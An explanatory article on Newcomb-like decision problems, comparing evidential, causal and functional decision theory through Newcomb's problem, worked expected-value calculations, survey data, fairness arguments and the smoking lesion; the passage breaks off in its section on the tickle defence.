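# Newcomb-like problems with accurate predictors, and whether to intervene on an act or on an algorithm's output

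## What the dispute over accurate predictors is about

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which an agent's choice is correlated with a relevant fact that the choice does not cause. In the best-known cases the correlation comes from a predictor, meaning anything that forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose among acts whose outcomes are uncertain, have argued over these problems for more than fifty years without agreeing even on the source of the difficulty. Some think that the standard theories of rational choice go wrong when an accurate predictor is involved. They think the agent should compare the possible outputs of its decision algorithm, the procedure that turns its beliefs, goals and observations into a choice, because the predictor has modelled that procedure. Others think that the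 theories are not at fault, and that stating each problem precisely and consistently would settle what to do.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner discussed it in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973. So many readers replied that Gardner passed their letters to Nozick, whose comments he printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

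An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this when choosing.

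| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two respectable principles conflict here. The first is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty, and someone who takes one box will almost certainly find the million, so by this calculation one-boxing is much better. The second principle, dominance, is simpler. It is to choose an act over another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so dominance favors two-boxing.

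Some readers challenged the dominance argument by denying that the opaque box's contents are settled before the agent chooses. The physicist Mohan Kalelkar suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until somebody opens it, just as the electron in the two-slit experiment has not definitely gone through either slit. Nozick answered with a variant in which the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. The agent's decision seems to be the same, and whatever the onlooker sees, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Nozick also pointed out that proponents of dominance expect the predictor to have foreseen their choice, leaving them with only $1,000, and still think it right to take both boxes.

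Dominance reasoning does need some restriction, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He is mistaken because studying makes passing more likely. A natural fix is to allow dominance reasoning only when the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act. This would rule it out in Newcomb's problem, where a full box is much more probable given one-boxing.

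Nozick had formulated that repair in the original article and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S, who died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not have the gene for it. The gene also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a professional baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would be a sign that S is his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice changes only the man's estimate of who his father is. He concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether the act influences the state.

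He also warned that a similar case with a clear answer is not enough to settle a hard case, because whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. The warning applies to much of the later literature, which consists of similar cases.

### Conditioning and intervention

The example of a barometer shows what separates the two main theories. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one directly influences another. The graph for this example has an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm.

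Suppose that pressure is low on 20 days in 100. On those days, the barometer needle reads low 90% of the time and a storm follows 75% of the time. On the other 80 days, the needle reads low 2.5% of the time and a storm follows 5% of the time. Storms then follow on 19% of all days.

Conditioning means revising probabilities as if one had learned that an event occurred, which keeps every correlation with it. A person who glances at the barometer and sees a low reading should be 90% confident that the pressure is low, and the probability of a storm rises accordingly:

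P(storm | needle = low) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.68

Intervention means setting a variable in the model by hand and recomputing only what depends on it. A person who opens the case and pushes the needle down has overridden the influence of pressure on the needle. Since no arrow leads from the needle to the weather, the probability of a storm stays where it was:

P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.19

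To work out the expected utility of an act, an agent needs the probability of each state if it performs that act, and the barometer gives two candidates for what "if" means. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that has the highest expected utility when one conditions on it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act that has the highest expected utility when one intervenes on it. Writing a for an act, s for a state and U for utility:

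EDT: choose the a with the highest Σ P(s | a) U(a, s)

CDT: choose the a with the highest Σ P(s | do(a)) U(a, s)

The do-notation is one of several ways to write CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes versions built on the probability of a conditional ("if I were to do this, that would be the case") and on hypotheses about what depends causally on the act. These versions agree whenever a case meets their background assumptions.

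EDT and CDT agree about most choices. They agree even about tampering with the barometer, because someone who pushes the needle knows that the push moved it, and the push is not evidence about the weather. They disagree only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, as it is for Nozick's would-be scholar and for the agent in Newcomb's problem. Conditioning on one-boxing makes it probable that the box contains the million, so EDT agents take one box. Intervening on the act does not change what is in the box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so CDT agents take both.

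### The exchange of April 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory behind safe AI, has promoted an alternative to both called functional decision theory (FDT). An agent following FDT chooses the best output for its decision algorithm, counting the effects of that output wherever the algorithm runs, including inside the predictor. Nate Soares of MIRI and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended FDT in the paper "Cheating Death in Damascus". An acquaintance of Soares responded to the paper in a long email, and in April 2017 MIRI published excerpts with Soares's replies as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*.

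The anonymous commenter liked the paper but disputed what it was about. The commenter thought people fail to formalise problems that contain high-performance predictors, and wrote, "It's not that people's decision theories are wrong". On this view, Soares and Levinstein had shown how to formalise such problems, by intervening on the algorithm instead of on the action. Once a problem was stated precisely enough and without contradiction, game theorists would reach the right answer with their ordinary tools. The commenter also objected to treating CDT as the position of mainstream game theory, arguing that game theorists do not normally consider these settings and that CDT is one possible response to a class of problems for which existing approaches are ambiguous. The commenter suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent, which would make it pointless to ask what anyone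 should do in them.

Soares did not accept the description. He argued that accurate predictors can exist, and that once one does, part of the future depends on the behaviour of the algorithm being predicted. On his view, an algorithm does better in that situation if its reasoning follows the causal structure of the world, as CDT and FDT do and EDT does not. It does better still if its reasoning also follows the logical structure, which includes facts such as that two runs of the same computation must agree. Only FDT does this. The theories would then give different advice about problems that everybody understands. His main example was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which game theorists firmly prescribe defection, but two agents who know that they both follow FDT cooperate.

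In the exchange's CDT graph of Newcomb's problem, a node called "Predisposition" is upstream of both the agent's act and the prediction, like air pressure in the barometer example. A CDT agent intervenes on the node "Act", which is like pushing the barometer's needle. The FDT graph replaces the predisposition with the agent's decision function, and the agent intervenes there, so the act and the prediction change together. A person looking at a barometer cannot set the air pressure, but it is much less obvious whether a deliberating agent can treat itself as setting the output of its own algorithm. The two graphs differ on that question.

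This makes the commenter's position harder to defend than it first looks. Two people could agree on every arrow in the diagram, every probability and every payoff, and still disagree about which node a decision sets. If the instruction "vary the algorithm's output" is part of the problem, then a precise statement does yield a single answer, but only because the statement already includes the method of choosing. If the instruction belongs to the theory, Soares is right that the theories conflict. The two correspondents disagree about more than where the instruction belongs, because they end up advising different acts. The commenter grants that the FDT algorithm is best when judged before the prediction, but holds that an agent who has since learned something about its situation should do whatever is then best for it, as under CDT.

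Causal decision theorists can similarly separate the disposition from the act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can say that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. The disposition matters because it is upstream of the prediction, but an agent already standing before the boxes is no longer choosing its disposition.

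The demand for precision also counts against FDT. Its followers have to work out what would be true if a computation returned a different output, and Soares conceded that nobody yet knew how to do this in general, only in many simple cases. An FDT agent's answer can be clear in a particular example because the example is so simple that people can tell by inspection which things would change together.

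### How philosophers divide

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2020, in their latest PhilPapers survey. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,785 philosophers took part, but 714 skipped this question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. Of the 1,071 who answered, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, while 31% gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one option).

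Specialists are much less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that sorts the answers by field, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The post's author, a convinced one-boxer, calls them "astonishingly wrong". A two-boxer will say that the people who have studied the question longest mostly got it right. This sample is too small to settle which reading is correct, and shared training would produce the same pattern as shared insight.

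Gardner's readers leaned the other way. Of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and five recommended some form of cheating. The remaining 17 rejected the problem: 13 thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor cannot exist because its existence would lead to a contradiction. The commenter's suspicion therefore dates back at least to the first public discussion of the problem, though only a minority of the letter writers shared it. The survey does little to test that suspicion, because philosophers were asked only "one box or two boxes?", without being told how accurate the predictor is or how it works.

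### What to ask of each case

In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but Nozick gives no figure for its accuracy and leaves the method of prediction open. The predictor might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures brain states. Nozick does specify, as shorter versions do not, that the predictor withholds the million if it foresees that the agent will base the choice on a random event. He leaves open whether the predictor makes its forecast before or after the agent begins to think about the problem. This mattered to several of Gardner's readers, who would try to settle on one box if the forecast came after they had begun to think, and would take both if it came earlier.

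The theories differ in which variable, if any, the agent sets. A CDT agent sets its act, and an FDT agent sets the output of its algorithm. An EDT agent only conditions on its act, treating it as evidence. When these three procedures lead to different acts, a graph of the case will usually show why.

The last step is to supply the missing details and see whether the disagreement survives. One such detail in Newcomb's problem is the predictor's accuracy. Some one-boxers hold that if the predictor were completely reliable, the agent would only be choosing between a million and a thousand. Howard Sobel argued that certainty changes nothing, because the agent would still have done better by taking both boxes. If the two sides agree once the problem is stated more fully, the commenter was right about that case, but if they still disagree after settling every arrow, probability and payoff, Soares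 was right. A fuller statement can also describe a situation that some kinds of agent could never be in, and Soares and the commenter also disagreed about what follows from that.

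## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time

Nozick didn't specify how often the predictor is right. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor that got 99% of its similar past forecasts right. With that figure, a small model is enough to work out what EDT, CDT and FDT agents would each do.

### One model and three calculations

The model has five nodes: disposition, prediction, box, act and payoff. An agent is disposed either to take one box or to take both, and it acts on its disposition. The prediction matches the disposition with probability 0.99 for each disposition. If only overall accuracy had to be 99%, a predictor could always predict one-boxing in a population where 99% take one box, and every two-boxer would get $1,001,000. The prediction determines whether the box is full. The payoff depends on the act and the box,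 and no arrow runs from the act to the box.

An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Since the act reveals the disposition, the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing at this point, but their own probabilities give $990,000.)

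An EDT agent can calculate the value of an act only if it thinks it might perform that act. If it were already certain that it would take both boxes, it could not calculate the value of taking one, so it would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this observation to Wolfgang Spohn and object that an EDT agent's choice can depend on what it already believes about itself. The calculation above assumes that the agent is not yet certain what it will do.

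A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which then carries no information about the prediction. Let p be the probability that the box is full:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. Even an agent that knows it follows CDT, and so puts p at about 0.01, will expect $11,000 from two-boxing and $10,000 from one-boxing.

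An FDT agent reads the disposition node as the output of its algorithm, and sets this output first to one-boxing and then to two-boxing. Each time the act follows for certain and the prediction follows with probability 0.99:

do(output = one box): 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

do(output = two boxes): 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The FDT agent takes one box. Its figures match the EDT agent's because this model has no outside factor that influences both the output and the payoff. If it had one, conditioning on the output would include the resulting correlation, but intervening on the output would not.

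Unlike the EDT and CDT calculations, the FDT calculation also depends on what the disposition node stands for. If it stood for a gene, the EDT and CDT figures would not change, but an FDT agent does not suppose that it can set its genes by deciding. The usual statement of the problem specifies that the predictor is reliable, but not what this node stands for.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

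A 99% predictor is far better than the conflict requires. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability q about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Conditioning favours one box when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000, so the condition becomes 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005. If the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, the two acts are equally good by this measure, at $500,500 each. At 51%, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000.

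In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis stated the condition in a form that also covers predictors that are more accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers, or the reverse. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. If the predictor has the same accuracy q for both, the difference is q − (1 − q), and the threshold for q is again 50.05%.

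FDT has the same threshold, provided that q is the probability that the prediction would match the algorithm's output whichever output it gave. CDT has no threshold, because p drops out of the comparison. Followers of all three theories therefore take both boxes when the predictor's accuracy is below 50.05%. Above that, CDT agents still take both boxes however accurate the predictor is, while followers of the other two theories take only one.

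### FDT's equation

Yudkowsky and Soares define CDT and FDT by two very similar equations:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E( V | do( FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a ) )

P is the agent's probability distribution over everything in its model, G is the graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. The variable a ranges over the available acts, and "argmax" picks the act for which the quantity after it is largest. That quantity is the expected value of V, the utility of the outcome, under the suppositions to the right of the bar. Removing the "do" from the CDT equation gives the EDT equation.

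In the CDT equation, the agent intervenes on ACT, a physical event. In the FDT equation, it intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), a variable for the FDT procedure's output on inputs P, G and x. A CDT agent conditions on having observed x, while an FDT agent uses x to select which variable to intervene on. This difference in how they use x doesn't matter in the standard problem, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box.

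The G in the FDT equation needs more arrows than the G in the CDT equation because it has to record subjunctive dependence. Two processes are subjunctively dependent when they agree because both compute the same function, whether or not either causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither sends the other a signal, and someone who sees one display can be fairly sure of the other. If the calculators are both pink, their matching color is only a correlation, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

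An agent and its predictor can be related in the same way as the calculators. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) modeled a predictive process as a replica of the agent, placed in a replica of the agent's predicament. If the replica runs the agent's algorithm on the agent's inputs, the same function determines both what the agent does and what the predictor sees the replica do. The link is weaker if the predictor's model is less faithful, and in the example the predictor's mistakes make up the remaining 1% of cases.

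An FDT agent takes its algorithm as given, rather than choosing one, and asks what would follow if that algorithm returned one answer or another. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, shows why this question is awkward. Let f be the agent's decision function and x its situation, and suppose that f(x) = b. The agent must still consider what would happen if f(x) = c, although a deterministic function that returns b for x cannot also return c. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deterministic CDT agent is in a similar position, since it compares several acts when physics allows it only one. The parallel is fair but incomplete, because CDT has Judea Pearl's account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. FDT has no counterpart, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph.

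### How a model can contain its own user's output

The FDT equation looks circular because the agent computes FDT(P, G, x) using a model that already contains a variable for the result. That variable's name also includes P and G, which together make up the model. If the model had to contain a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever.

The underlines in the equation show how to avoid the problem. FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the agent ends up choosing, while FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is the name of a variable, built from descriptions of P, G and x. An agent can use the name without knowing the variable's value, just as a person can write "6288 + 1048" before working out the sum. The agent finds the variable with that name, supposes it to have each possible value in turn, and calculates what would follow. It knows the true value only after it has finished.

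It still needs a finite way to describe itself. The trick is called quining, and ordinary English is enough to show it:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction prints the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. The text contains a quotation of its first half and a recipe for rebuilding the whole from that quotation, rather than a full copy of itself. Programs that print their own source code can be written the same way. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, establishes the general result that for any computable procedure that operates on a program's text, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. An FDT agent can therefore construct the name of the variable for its own output, and the self-reference is harmless,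 but the theorem does not provide the arrows leading out of that variable.

### Should an agent that is nearly sure the box is full take both?

An FDT agent that understands its own reasoning knows that it will take one box. It also knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, so it is 99% confident that the million is already there. If it holds that confidence fixed and compares the acts, two boxes look better:

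One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

Yudkowsky and Soares call this a common objection and answer that the agent should still take only one box. The agent is confident that the box is full because it expects its algorithm to return "one box". To evaluate two-boxing, it has to suppose that the algorithm returns "two boxes", and then it no longer has that reason to expect a full box. It again calculates an expected $11,000 for two-boxing. An algorithm that went from "the box is almost certainly full" to "so take both" would be a two-boxing algorithm, and a predictor that had modelled it would usually have left the box empty, without any signal travelling back in time.

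The answer shows that the FDT agent is consistent, since its own theory never favours changing its mind. A two-boxer can accept this and still object that the agent correctly believes the boxes probably contain $1,001,000, yet is about to leave $1,000 of it behind. The agent's only reason for disregarding this is that it evaluates acts by supposing different outputs of its algorithm, and the two-boxer disputes that procedure.

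Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance cannot settle the dispute between CDT and FDT, because it compares acts while holding everything else fixed, and the theories disagree about what to hold fixed. A CDT agent holds the prediction fixed, so two-boxing dominates. An FDT agent holds fixed the link between the prediction and its own output, so switching to two-boxing makes it worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT approach to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They are right that the appeal to dominance presupposes a way of imagining alternatives. But someone facing two boxes may find it much easier to imagine their contents staying the same than to imagine a mathematical function having a different value, and many two-boxers start from the assumption that the contents stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge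 theories by how much their followers win.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In a group of 100 one-boxers and a group of 100 two-boxers, a 99% accurate predictor would be expected to get 99 choices right in each. Ninety-nine of the one-boxers would then get $1,000,000 and the other nothing, for an average of $990,000. Ninety-nine of the two-boxers would get $1,000 and the other $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000. Everyone can foresee these results. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price therefore conclude that CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option, in a version of the argument that appears in Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024). Lewis reported a shorter version, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which one-boxers put to two-boxers like him.

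Lewis replied that he never had a choice about the million. It was already missing when he chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in the box before anyone acts irrationally. James Joyce defended two-boxing in the same way in 1999. On this view, the winnings show which choice the predictor rewards, and that choice can still be irrational.

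Lewis did not think that the reply would convert anyone, because a follower of EDT can never be in the two-boxer's position of knowing in advance that the predictor has reserved the million for the choice she thinks irrational. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational according to EDT. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing, so the announcement contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that neither side could refute the other from premises that both accept. A follower of FDT can't be in the two-boxer's position either if the predictor models the algorithm's output, because whichever output he promised to reward would become the best one.

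Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some predictors do reward bad reasoning. They imagine an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else. Nobody should start choosing alphabetically because of this example. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures those who meet some minimum standard of rationality. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's predictor is no different and merely happens to favour followers of EDT and FDT.

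Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "the problem rewards irrationality" may explain why a rule already known to be bad, such as choosing alphabetically, succeeds, but that it begs the question against a new theory when the dispute is over whether one-boxing is rational. They also argue that the cases differ, because the alphabetical predictor responds to how an agent reaches its choice, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to which choice the agent will make. Any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever its reasons. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

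The distinction is real, as the alphabetical chooser illustrates. It would also collect Newcomb's million, because "one box" comes before "two boxes" in the alphabet, which confirms that the predictor does not inspect anyone's reasoning. But this weakens the argument from results, since winning the million is not enough to show that an agent's decision theory is good. Supporters of FDT therefore have to appeal to its record across many problems. This requires knowing which problems count as fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define this precisely. One of their examples is a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses and others may win.

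### What two-boxers say about fairness

Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), argues that comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair because the two groups do not have the same opportunities. Two-boxers can make this argument without claiming that the predictor looks at people's reasoning. In a game Wells calls Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who does not, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up far richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind in every round, while Green could not have done better.

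Wells thinks the same explanation fits Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans brains for some neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Only the people with the property find a million in front of them. On this explanation, one-boxers get rich because the predictor offers them more, despite the choice they then make.

A defender of FDT will answer that eye colour has nothing to do with an algorithm's output, whereas a prediction may depend on that output. This is a good answer if the scan lets the predictor work out what the algorithm will return, but a poor one if the neural property is only a correlate of one-boxing, as a gene might be. Even if the scan does let the predictor work out the output, the two sides would still disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares think it absurd to say that agents have no control over what they output. The two-boxer agrees that she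 controls her act, but denies that this gives her any control over a prediction made yesterday.

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, works through the question of which comparison is fair in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica compares what each of them would win on average over many rounds. Chloe protests that Erica's rounds contain more money, and proposes asking how each act would have done in the same rounds. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are:

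| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds a one-boxer would face (box full 99% of the time) | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Rounds a two-boxer would face (box full 1% of the time) | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares the average payoffs, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Chloe compares figures within a row, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. They agree on all four numbers. Chloe's rule has problems in other games. If the money is behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects her not to open, then whichever door she chooses, her rule favors the other one in the rounds she would face, and she has to revise her idea of equal opportunity. By the end she judges a person's rationality by how much wealth she creates over the long run rather than how much she has.

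Some two-boxers use the argument from results against EDT. In another of Wells's games, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor forecasts which the agent will do and sets a light by a rule that depends on both the forecast and the contents. Under this rule, whether the light is on or off, paying is evidence that the box holds the cheque. An EDT agent that saw the light would therefore pay the $3,000. Foreseeing this, it spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. The coin gives every agent the same chances here, so Wells thinks the difference in winnings does reflect on the theories. An FDT agent would do as well as the CDT agent, since the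 coin does not depend on any agent's output.

Weatherson's example is a signalling game. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "Up" or "Down", after which a demon who has predicted the agent's strategy tries to guess the coin. An EDT agent says "Up" for heads and "Down" for tails. This tells the demon how the coin landed, and the agent earns 40 or 44 units, an average of 42. Under a version of CDT that Gallow has defended, the agent always says "Up", so the demon has to guess at random. The payoffs are then 40, 400, 40 and 28 with equal probability, an average of 127. Most of this average comes from the 400, which an agent earns when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong, even though the two agents act differently only after tails. Weatherson does not take this as a reason to adopt Gallow's theory, which earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that for almost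 any two theories, somebody can find cases in which each earns more than the other, and that followers of EDT cannot coherently accept the argument from higher earnings in one case and reject it in another.

He objects that the argument from results ranks theories by which it would have been best to adopt at the start, while followers of EDT and CDT choose by looking only at what is still open to them. He exempts theories like FDT, the one in Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). An FDT agent considers what its algorithm's output would have brought about from the beginning, so its rule for choosing matches the argument. The match is so close that the argument can hardly persuade anyone who rejects the rule. Wells makes a similar point about EDT. The "expected return" that one-boxers cite in their favor is just expected utility calculated by conditioning, and a causal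 decision theorist already denies that rational choice consists in maximizing that.

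## The smoking lesion, where nothing predicts the choice

EDT and FDT agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they choose differently in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 1980 work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, smoking is harmless. Smokers still get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and separately gives nearly all of them a fatal cancer. An agent knows all this and would enjoy smoking, but she can't observe whether she has the lesion. She must decide whether to smoke, and nobody has predicted her choice.

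### What the three theories advise

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The problem does not specify how common the lesion is or how closely it goes with smoking. Suppose that half the population has it, and that 80% of these people smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, so:

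P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

P(cancer | refrain) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206

An EDT agent conditions on each act and refrains:

Smoke: 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $207,000

Refrain: 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

A much weaker correlation would also stop her from smoking. Smoking is worth a thousandth as much to her as survival, so she refrains whenever the cancer rate is more than 0.1 percentage points higher among smokers than among non-smokers.

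A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.5. The probability of cancer is then also 0.5 whatever she does, and she smokes:

Smoke: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

Refrain: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Almost everyone thinks EDT's advice is wrong here, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent either has the lesion or doesn't, and refraining from smoking only costs her the $1,000. Topper compares it to giving up coffee because some people have a gene that makes them both enjoy coffee and develop cancer. Lewis objected that EDT recommends managing the news one receives. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they don't think his example, Newcomb's problem, shows this, since FDT and other theories also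 recommend taking one box there. The lesion is a better example because FDT recommends smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for FDT adds a detail that most versions leave out. Since the lesion affects people's tastes, they assume that smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion and −$1 to an agent without it, and that she can't tell which preferences her calculation uses. Her act could therefore depend on either of two versions of the FDT calculation. For the version that values smoking, p is her probability of having the lesion. Changing this version's output from "refrain" to "smoke" changes her act only if she has the lesion, and it doesn't change p. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000, or $500 if p is 0.5. The version that dislikes smoking refrains. In a population of such agents, everyone with the lesion would smoke and nobody else would, so smoking would be an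 even surer sign of cancer than in the example above, but FDT would still recommend it to those who like it.

### Why a lesion is not a predictor

Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed in 1978 that the model for Newcomb's problem also fits the smoking lesion problem with the labels changed. The lesion replaces the disposition to take both boxes, cancer replaces the prediction, death replaces the empty box, and smoking replaces two-boxing. EDT and CDT agents can use the same model for both problems. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must therefore either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain.

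An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem, because the two causal graphs differ in structure as well as in labels. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her algorithm's output to her act and to the prediction, while in the lesion problem the only arrow from that output runs to her act.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two calculators helps to explain the missing arrow. The calculators agree because they compute the same sum, and they would agree even if humans had built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently had built the other. A scribe who writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays also depends on the sum, but through ordinary causation, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. On their account, an accurate predictor is like the second calculator, but the lesion doesn't compute anything.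 It influences her preferences, which her algorithm takes as given, and a different output would not have given her a different lesion.

This depends on how she got the lesion. If a being that could foresee people's choices had implanted it before birth in everyone who was going to smoke, the lesion would depend on the algorithm's output, just as the million does. An FDT agent would then not smoke, but a CDT agent still would.

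Yudkowsky and Soares also give a test, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, to show that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first makes her take only one box and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. She would pay for this commitment because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor is also 99% accurate about agents bound in this way, the commitment raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. The second stops her from smoking and takes effect before any cancer has spread. She would refuse it even if it were free, because it takes away $1,000 of enjoyment without improving her chance of survival.

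A two-boxer can accept all of this, since CDT can recommend becoming a one-boxer before the forecast without recommending one-boxing itself. If the offer came after the forecast, the CDT agent would turn down both commitments. The test does show that a commitment can help against a predictor if the agent makes it early enough, whereas no commitment ever helps against the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that an agent who never signed anything should still act as if she had, and a two-boxer denies that.

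### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it advises against smoking at all. Their reply, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, starts by asking how the lesion gets people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a craving, and people can usually tell when they have a craving. Once the agent has taken this "tickle" into account, her decision to smoke is no further evidence of the lesion:

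P(cancer | craving, smoke) = P(cancer | craving, refrain)

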